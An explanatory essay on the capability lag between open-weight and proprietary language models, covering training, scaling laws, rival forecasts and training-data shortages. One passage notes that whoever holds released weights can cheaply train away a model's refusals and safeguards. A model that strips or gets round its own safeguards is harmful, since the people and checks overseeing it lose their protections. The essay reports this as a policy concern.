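# Can open-weight AI models catch up with proprietary ones, and what would a shortage of training data change?

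## What open-weight and proprietary models are, and what goes into training them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, units that average about 0.8 of an English word. Based on the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The calculation uses billions or trillions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and change the model without its maker's help.

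Some developers publish that file, and their models are open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers, or those of a licensed cloud company, and sell access; their models are proprietary, or closed. The strongest public models of late 2026 are proprietary and come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) put the lag at about three months on 3 December 2026, on one broad index. Whether the lag can disappear depends a good deal on who can get enough chips and text, since training requires both.

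### What a holder of the weights can do

A customer of a hosted service sends text to the maker's servers and gets text back. The maker chooses which version of the model to run, sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on machines with no outside connection, which keeps private data on site, and can keep using the same version indefinitely. When Amazon (2026) launched its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or customize them with their own data.

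Customizing mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The American company Fireworks, for instance, fine-tuned Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, to reason more briefly. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the result as a separate model. Those who hold a model's weights can also adapt it to different chips. Huawei announced support for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its Ascend systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

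The same freedom lets anyone who has the weights train away the refusals and other safeguards that the maker built in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that this takes little money or effort, and that a maker cannot recall weights once they are public. Licence terms offer weak protection. The paper cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

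Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which is much like using a proprietary one. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service or download its weights.

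A model can start out proprietary and become open-weight later. Moonshot AI put K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It met that deadline. Z.ai, another Chinese company, launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November without weights, which it planned to release after "necessary safety hardening" (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). A model is proprietary until its weights are released, even if the company usually releases them, so the relevant date for an open-weight model is the day its weights appear.

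### Why open-weight is not the same as open source

Companies and journalists often call these models open source, which usually overstates what the makers have released. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the training data itself.

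Almost no developer near the frontier goes that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the data recipe. (Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this finding, but those don't mention data. The requirement for a recipe comes from the 2024 definition.) As an example of a fuller release, Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

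Licences vary too. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, publishes its V4 models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, as did Z.ai for GLM-5.3. The Korean company Motif Technologies bars commercial use of Motif 3.

The missing data are probably the more serious omission for a competitor. A rival who downloads K3.1 Pro can build on what the model has learned, but cannot retrain it from scratch or train a larger model on the same data. When a developer does publish its data, they can make up much of another model's training set. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on Motif's model, reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from a collection that Nvidia had put online for anyone to use.

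### From raw text to a working assistant

Training begins with pretraining, the broadest and usually the longest stage. The developer gathers text, filters it and cuts it into tokens. The text for Motif 3, for example, initially came from 19 datasets and included web pages, program code, mathematics, legal documents and specialized technical material. The model then predicts each next token in the text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time.

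Training is repetitive and uses an enormous amount of text. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project trained a model with 8.59 billion parameters. In the first phase, the project adjusted the model's weights three million times, processing about 2.1 million tokens before each adjustment. In the second phase, it increased the share of mathematics and code and made another 500,000 adjustments, each after about 8.4 million tokens. The two phases used about 10.5 trillion tokens in total.

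A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. A growing part uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error. The developer builds environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. For example, a task might be to repair a broken program, with tests that pass only if the repair is correct. The model attempts each task many times, the scoring program marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to high marks.

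Building good environments is hard, since a model learns nothing useful from an unsolvable task or a score that rewards the wrong thing. According to SiliconANGLE, Z.ai used a separate "judge agent" for GLM-5.3 to check that each challenge was solvable before the model tried it, and generated the reward signal automatically.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can improve a model whose pretraining is already done. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2% without a new round of pretraining. The gain is only a rough measure of what the extra post-training achieved, because the test is Moonshot's own and the company also changed how some layers handle long inputs.

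Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, often a rival's. Synthetic data is training data generated by a model or another program rather than written by a person. Text from a stronger model is synthetic data, and training on it is distillation.

### How model size, text and compute trade off

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Developers measure the budget as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is

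C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to change the weights.

The goal is to minimize the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

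A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses to

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly, and a surplus of either N or D does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

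*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found errors in DeepMind's original fit, whose published constants imply several times more text per parameter than DeepMind used. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

To test the new law, DeepMind built Chinchilla and compared it with Gopher, its large 2021 model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same compute. With the corrected constants, the formula's penalty for too little text is 0.13 for Gopher and 0.08 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's lower penalty outweighs the effect of its smaller size, so the predicted loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule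 of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute.

For a training budget of C = 10^27 FLOP, setting D = 20N gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Solving for N gives about 2.9 trillion parameters, so D is about 58 trillion tokens, or some 46 trillion English words. One H100 chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 80,000 years to do this training, so 100,000 of them would take nine or ten months. The corrected formula gives a somewhat larger model, with about 3.3 trillion parameters, and 50 trillion tokens. Both results extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest model in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters.

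Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about as many as the model in the example, but only about 104 billion are active for each token. Like nearly all large open-weight models of 2026, it is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them. In K3.1 Pro, a token uses 16 of 896 such blocks, plus two that are always on. The N in C = 6ND counts only active parameters, so training a model like this on 58 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the budget in the example. The 20-to-1 rule came from models in which every parameter is active, and it applies only loosely to mixtures of experts.

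Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. It minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers overtrain them, using more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. The Japanese model with 8.59 billion parameters was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, or about 1,200 per parameter. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with 67 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.02 for the smaller model and 1.98 for the larger one. The smaller model therefore predicts slightly worse, but it needs only about an eighth of the computation to produce each token.

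Overtraining is now normal among open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by August 2025 recent ones were using 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 optimum, or roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, and the ratio had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Models that are cheap to run therefore need a lot of training text. A developer short of new text can make more than one pass (a complete reading in training) through its dataset, but after enough repetition the model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one.

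### The leading models in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The order in which these models came out matters more than their exact release dates. Epoch AI published tests of both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Willison had already quoted a score for Gemini 4 Argon, a version of Gemini 4, on 23 October. For open-weight models, the dates are when the weights were released. Most of the sizes come from Raschka's gallery, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) also gives Ergo's total. The figure for GLM-5.3 is an estimate based on the sizes of GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) and GLM-5.4 (about 750 billion).

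| Model | Maker | Country | Release | Published size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | November 2026 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | By 17 November 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 (Argon) | Google | US | By 23 October 2026 | None |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active |
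| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | By 16 October 2026 | Probably about 750 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | China | 24 April 2026 | 284 billion, 13 billion active |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | China | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion plus a 196-billion memory table, 8 to 16 billion active |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | US | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active |

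The best open-weight models are Chinese, but companies in other countries now release them too. Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026, and the French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter one two weeks later.

Six releases come up again and again in arguments about the distance between the two groups. GPT-4 was proprietary and the other five are open-weight:

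- GPT-4 (OpenAI): 14 March 2023
- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): 23 July 2024
- DeepSeek-R1: 20 January 2025
- Kimi K3: 27 July 2026
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 4 November 2026
- Amazon Ergo: 1 December 2026

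## Three forecasts: open models draw level, stay months behind, or fall further back

People who follow open-weight models closely disagree about how their lag behind proprietary models will change. Some expect it to disappear. Others think open models will keep pace but never catch up. Still others expect the lag to grow because the leading developers have so many more chips. These groups aren't sharply divided, and one of the best-known forecasters moved from one to another during 2026.

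### Drawing level

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", investors' slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out. The memo leaked through a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, verified the text and published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the writer.

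Sernau's evidence came from about six weeks of work by outside developers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, leaked in early March. Within weeks, developers had taught it to follow instructions, shrunk it to run on a laptop, and built chatbots on it for a few hundred dollars. Researchers at Berkeley spent $100 training one, Koala, and asked people to compare it with ChatGPT. People preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

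Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made fine-tuning inexpensive by reducing how many numbers have to be trained. A layer of a model may contain a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, nearly 17 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. With LoRA, the developer leaves the table unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of one tall, narrow table and one short, wide one. If the narrow side is eight numbers across, the two small tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the full table. Developers can also combine these corrections, so one person can add dialogue and another can add reasoning without repeating the original training.

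Sernau concluded that small models that improve daily would overtake huge ones that are slow to change, because cheap updates let thousands of people try ideas at once. Secrecy wouldn't protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for rivals and taking what they knew with them. Customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. Sernau expected open alternatives to surpass both companies' models unless the companies changed course.

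The argument about size has held up poorly. Sernau thought giant models were slowing Google down, and pointed to what people could do with fewer than 20 billion parameters. But open developers have come closest to the frontier by building giant models themselves, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned the argument into company strategy in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 405B. Zuckerberg wrote that Linux, which many firms improved together, had displaced most of the closed versions of the Unix operating system that computer makers once sold, and that AI would go the same way. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that he also appealed to privacy, to the safety that comes from many people scrutinizing a model, and to the improvements outsiders would make. Zuckerberg expected Llama models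 to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. They weren't, and Meta backed away from open releases for a time. In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a 6,500-word essay. Its main point, Nolan (2026) reports, is that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which is more an argument about who should have the best models than a forecast.

By 2026, the case for open models drawing level rested on well-staffed laboratories, mostly Chinese, that trained large models from scratch, and no longer on hobbyists with laptops.

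One advantage these laboratories have is that ideas spread. Researchers change jobs, gossip and publish, and competitors who hear that something works have a better idea of where to look. Ho doubts that open models will catch up but gives two examples of ideas spreading this way. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. And a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, knowing only the outline of its design.

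Catching up also costs less than inventing new methods, because a follower can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast from the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert and Brand report that an engineer at Moonshot AI said it helps that the company is only trying to catch up, not push the frontier.

The most formal part of the case concerns diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares companies whose training budgets grow exponentially with "meek" developers whose budgets stay constant. Chips and methods improve for both, so the meek developers' effective compute also grows every year, though more slowly than the leaders'. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the leaders' performance advantage still dwindles.

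The scaling law makes it clear why. If a developer divides each budget C between parameters and tokens in the best way, the loss above the floor E shrinks as a power of compute:

L − E = k/C^0.178

Here k is a constant, and the exponent is ab/(a + b), calculated from the corrected values of a and b. Ten times more compute always removes about a third of the remaining loss, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The remaining loss is 0.214 at 10^23 FLOP and 0.142 at 10^24, a difference of 0.072. Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, the difference is only 0.021. Because no model can get below E, a follower that trains with 10^26 FLOP is at most 0.062 behind any rival with the same kind of text and methods, however much compute the rival uses.

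This calculation assumes that everyone is learning to predict the same fixed body of text, which leaves out reinforcement learning. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, finds long-run convergence on loss and on benchmarks whose scores level off, but says the result depends on the choice of metric. A small difference in loss could still matter for long tasks. If a model's chance of a mistake at each step falls in proportion to the remaining loss, a leader with ten times the compute makes a third fewer mistakes per step and can manage tasks 50% longer. As both models improve, the difference in loss shrinks toward zero, but the difference in task length grows. When the follower can handle 10 hours of work, the leader can handle 15, and when the follower reaches 100 hours, the leader is at 150.

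Convergence in loss does not shorten the lag. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given loss later, by the time its compute takes to grow tenfold, however small the difference in loss. So open models could become nearly as good as closed ones and still be months behind.

The last part of the argument is that open developers build on one another's work. In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) argues that these developers are laboratories, in reply to the usual objection that a training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, too much for a group of volunteers. A closed company runs hundreds of internal experiments, but its researchers share one culture and one set of tools, which limits what they think of trying. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and the French company Mistral have different starting points and face different shortages. Each publishes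 what it finds, so the others can use the results immediately.

Kimi K3 is an example. It uses a new form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Interconnects traces this form to Gated DeltaNet, a design that appeared in late 2024 and owes much to academic researchers. Moonshot developed its own variant, Alibaba and Nvidia moved to related designs, and by mid-2026 the idea was in a model near the frontier. Moonshot says that this and other changes let K3 get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as Kimi K2 did.

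Releasing a model's weights also lets other companies supply the computing capacity to run it. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that public weights would let other organizations host the model, spreading it far beyond the chips Moonshot controls.

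Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same publications, which weakens the argument from sharing. Gee grants this but thinks they absorb the ideas more slowly. Even so, closed companies can use everything open developers publish as well as their own secrets. Sharing may well speed open developers up, but it's hard to see how it alone would take them past the leaders.

If this forecast is right, the lag should fall to weeks by the end of 2028, and at some point an open-weight model should rank first on a broad index on the day its weights are released. A lag still at three months or more, on tests developers had no chance to prepare for, would be strong evidence against the forecast. One version that gave an exact date has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026) extended a line through the lags on a single index and found that it reached zero on 3 December, a result reported in *A Frontier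 Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had not taken the projection very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks showed an almost flat trend at just under five months.

### Staying a few months behind

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models, is one of the most prominent advocates of open models, but he doesn't expect them to catch up with proprietary ones. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new release every four to six months sets off talk that open models have never been closer to the frontier, yet the gap had held at about six months. He thought the most likely outcome "by far" was that the best open models would keep trailing by six to nine months.

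The reasoning is partly economic. A leading company releases a model that can do a valuable new task, and customers pay well for it. Some months later, an open model can do the same task at a fraction of the price. By then the leader's latest model can do another new task, so customers who want the best still have a reason to pay, and their money funds the next model.

Lambert was puzzled that the leaders' far larger budgets had not widened their lead, and suggested that diminishing returns to compute might explain this. Lambert thought distillation had helped followers stay close but would help less as training relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mainly from its own attempts. Lambert also thought public benchmarks were a poorer guide to which abilities matter than the leading companies' own judgment. To take the lead, open models would need a fundamental discovery,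 such as a way to combine separately trained parts of models or a hundredfold cut in the cost of training. Lambert thought this was most likely to happen in China, because its laboratories share so much.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) presents a similar picture, dividing the history of language models into three eras. Each era begins when a leading company develops a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead. Competitors then work out the method, adopt it and close the gap, until another new method starts the next era. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single set of benchmarks can't measure progress across all three eras, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They therefore used school mathematics and trivia for the first era, competition mathematics and expert questions for the second, and long programming and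 research tasks for the third. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open developers took to match an early closed model of that era.

| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
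| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude from this that the time open models take to catch up halves with every era. But there are only three eras, and the neat halving depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the model that opened the last one. They chose Opus because users found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. The table also shows little about how far open models were behind the leader at any given moment. When Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with a score of 86, OpenAI was already selling GPT-4o, which scored 95.5.

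If the halving continued, the next catch-up would take about ten weeks and the one after about five, which would put open models almost level. But catch-up times probably can't shrink that far. Ho points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, and supposes that this takes three months.

Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its model and partly to the benchmarks, since a developer can raise a public score by building reinforcement learning environments that resemble the test. They also consider whether safety testing makes the followers look closer than they are by delaying the leaders' releases. Testing does take time, but such delays are not new. After it finished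 training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it.

Within days of K3's launch on 16 July 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. DeepSeek-R1 had also come close to the frontier, in January 2025, but Lambert credited that to a quick switch to reasoning models. Lambert found K3 more impressive because Moonshot had done well at everything at once, from data to algorithms to training environments, with far less money than its American rivals. Lambert thought distillation had contributed little.

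Lambert offers several explanations for how Moonshot could do this, but acknowledges that nobody outside can tell which matters most. One is the lower cost of catching up. Chinese laboratories also have fewer customers, which leaves more of their computers free for training, and they seem to have more chips than before, some smuggled and some in data centres abroad. Lambert and Brand, who visited several of the companies in April, were struck by the small teams of young researchers focused solely on making one model very good. By July they were also hearing that Chinese companies had begun to buy training data from outside suppliers.

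The estimate has since risen slightly. In *Podcast #21* on 2 December, Lambert and Brand (2026) estimated that the best Chinese models were four to six months behind and said that American open-weight models had usually trailed by eight or nine months.

On this view, the lag should keep varying within a range of months through 2028, jumping when a leading developer introduces something new and shrinking as others work out how to do it. This pattern would break if an open developer made the next major advance first and closed companies had to catch up, or if the lag grew to more than a year and stayed there.

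### Falling further back

Ho's argument starts from compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. A company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users. It can compensate only by getting more out of each chip than its rivals do, because a method that helps both sides equally leaves the ratio at ten to one.

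Epoch AI's essay considers three ways a poorer laboratory could get more from its compute. First, it could invent better methods. Having less compute does encourage efficiency, but Ho thinks the richer companies probably still have the advantage, because testing a new method takes compute, some methods help more at larger scale, and the leaders can outbid others for researchers. Second, it could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods in turn, especially if its models have public weights. Third, it could train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho finds this the most promising, and guesses that it makes a follower's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times.

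A follower's disadvantage in compute can be converted roughly into a time lag. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the chips and equally good methods is then one year behind. If distillation makes its compute go four times as far, the remaining disadvantage is 2.5-fold and the lag is log10(2.5) = 0.4 years, or about five months. If the leaders' advantage in chips then grows to thirtyfold and nothing else changes, the lag becomes ten and a half months. The tenfold growth rate is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but at any constant rate the lag stays the same unless the follower's proportional disadvantage changes.

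Ho guesses, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap had changed little up to April 2026, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't changed much either. Ho thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, because American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and Chinese factories cannot quickly replace them. It might well widen, given how fast American companies were building data centres. Ho is unsure about the longer run, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make enough at home. Ho also says that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn these forecasts.

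One objection to Ho's argument is that having more money and chips has not reliably put laboratories in the lead. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a discussion that Lambert quoted in November that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok had regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more. Patel rated Moonshot's researchers about as highly as those of the leading American companies, but thought a shortage of compute and users was holding Moonshot back. His remarks therefore support Ho's argument as much as they challenge it.

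Some people in the Chinese industry are more pessimistic. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, spoke on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. After mentioning Zhipu's latest open releases, Tang said that some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that "our gap might still be widening" was probably closer to the truth, since most American models remained closed (translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The headline of Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) is more certain than Tang was, because it omits the "might".

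Tang was comparing countries rather than open and proprietary models, though here the two comparisons are nearly the same. Tang's reason for the warning seems to be that Chinese companies show most of what they have while American companies keep much of theirs hidden, so public comparisons make China look better than it is. Tang gave no measurements and was speaking six months before Kimi K3.

At the same event, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and put much of it into research on the next generation, whereas Alibaba used most of its compute to meet existing commitments. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Yao Shunyu of Tencent seemed closer to expecting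 cycles, saying that Chinese teams could reproduce almost anything within months once somebody had proved it possible, but that too few people were willing to bet on an unproven idea.

The leading companies may also gain an advantage by using their own models for research. A company with the best model can have many copies of it write code and run experiments for the next one. It can start before anyone else has access to the model, and it has the chips to run more copies than its rivals. If the next model is a better researcher, the advantage compounds. Ho thought in April that the gains were noticeable but not yet decisive, and that they would probably become decisive within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Lambert disagrees. In Interconnects, he describes "lossy self-improvement", in which adding more agents and compute to a problem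 brings more duplication and waste. He expects AI to become central to research without letting one company pull far ahead.

Before K3, Lambert nevertheless expected the American companies to draw clearly ahead, for other reasons given in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Millions of people use the leading companies' coding agents for real work, and those companies can train their next models on what succeeded and what failed. Open developers see little of this data because their users run the models elsewhere. Lambert also predicted that Chinese laboratories would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of 2026, and that the effect would appear in their models three to nine months later. By July, Lambert was saying that the gap seemed to be narrowing instead. The funding prediction could still come true, since its effects could appear as late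 as the autumn of 2027.

Florian Brand expects the leading developers to keep more of their strongest models to themselves or to selected partners, while abilities just below the frontier become cheap and common. Open models could then stay equally far behind the best public model while falling further behind the best model in existence, so which forecast proved right would depend on which of the two open models were compared with.

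We predict that the lag will lengthen over the next two years, perhaps to a year or more, as the new American data centres come into use. If the lag is still under six months at the end of 2028 even though the leaders' advantage in compute has grown severalfold, that would be strong evidence against the argument from compute. If that advantage has not grown, a steady lag is what Ho's reasoning implies.

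### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few factual questions:

- Has the lag been shrinking at all? Dborin got a falling line from one index and a flat one from 18 benchmarks, so the answer depends on which tests one trusts, and on how far developers have trained for them.
- How much compute do open developers have left for training? Lin said in January that existing commitments took most of Alibaba's. Lambert thinks that having few customers is one of the Chinese laboratories' main advantages. Both could be right about different companies.
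- Can better methods make up for a tenfold disadvantage, or only for part of it?
- How much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders' outputs? Ho considers this their best tool, while Lambert thinks it had little to do with K3.
- Will AI speed up research mainly at the companies that own the best models, or will the gains spread as quickly as other ideas have?
- Will the developers who come closest to the frontier go on releasing their weights? Every forecast of a short lag assumes that they will.
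- Will there be enough text? The calculation of diminishing returns lets both sides use as many tokens as the formula asks for, about 50 trillion at 10^27 FLOP. If new text runs out first, the leaders lose one of the things their extra compute was supposed to buy, unless they can pay for data that the followers can't get.

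## Two opposite arguments about what a shortage of text would do to the race

People who expect training text to run short disagree about who would benefit. Some think the leaders would lose part of their advantage, because extra chips are worth less without extra text. Others think the leaders would pull further ahead, because they can pay for data that followers can't get. A third view is that text hardly matters to the race any more, now that so much of training is reinforcement learning.

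### How a shortage could bring developers closer together

So far, most developers have trained on much the same public text. *Where is the AI moat*, a post in the newsletter Better Than Random, gives this as one reason it is hard for any company to protect a lead. The argument is stronger if the text is finite and the leader runs out first.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times more text. If there is no more text, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model. In the scaling law, that reduces the penalty for a small model but not the penalty for too little text, so the leader gains less from its extra compute. A follower needs less text, so it reaches the limit later and loses less.

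In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public stock of text is roughly 300 trillion tokens. They estimated that a developer who had used all of it could still make gains by enlarging its model, up to what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring if text were unlimited. Progress would then level off, and developers who were behind could approach the same level.

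Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence even without a shortage. They reason that predicting human text takes a limited set of abilities, and that larger models mostly add the rarer ones. In versions of their model where the leaders' spending stops growing after five years, perhaps for lack of data, the difference in loss barely changes. Their comparison is extreme, since the follower spends only $1,000 on training. At their growth rates, the follower falls further behind for about three years before it starts to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* warns that convergence may take a long time, so open developers could lose ground for years even if the argument is right.

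Developers also do not have equal access to public text. Many start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that covers only part of the web, while the large laboratories run their own crawlers. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The data wall is important* guessed that going beyond Common Crawl could help by a factor of ten, though probably not a hundred.

### How a shortage could favour the richest

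In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that developers would find ways around the shortage, such as synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and would keep them secret. He argued that the best methods had been public until recently, so everyone was doing roughly the same thing and newcomers could compete. With secret methods, some laboratories might get stuck while others advanced quickly, and open source would have "a much harder time competing".

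Open developers have done better than that so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which checks Aschenbrenner's predictions against the evidence available in mid-2026, puts DeepSeek V4 about three to six months behind the proprietary frontier. The method behind o1 turned out to be one of the main ways forward, and it did not stay secret for long.

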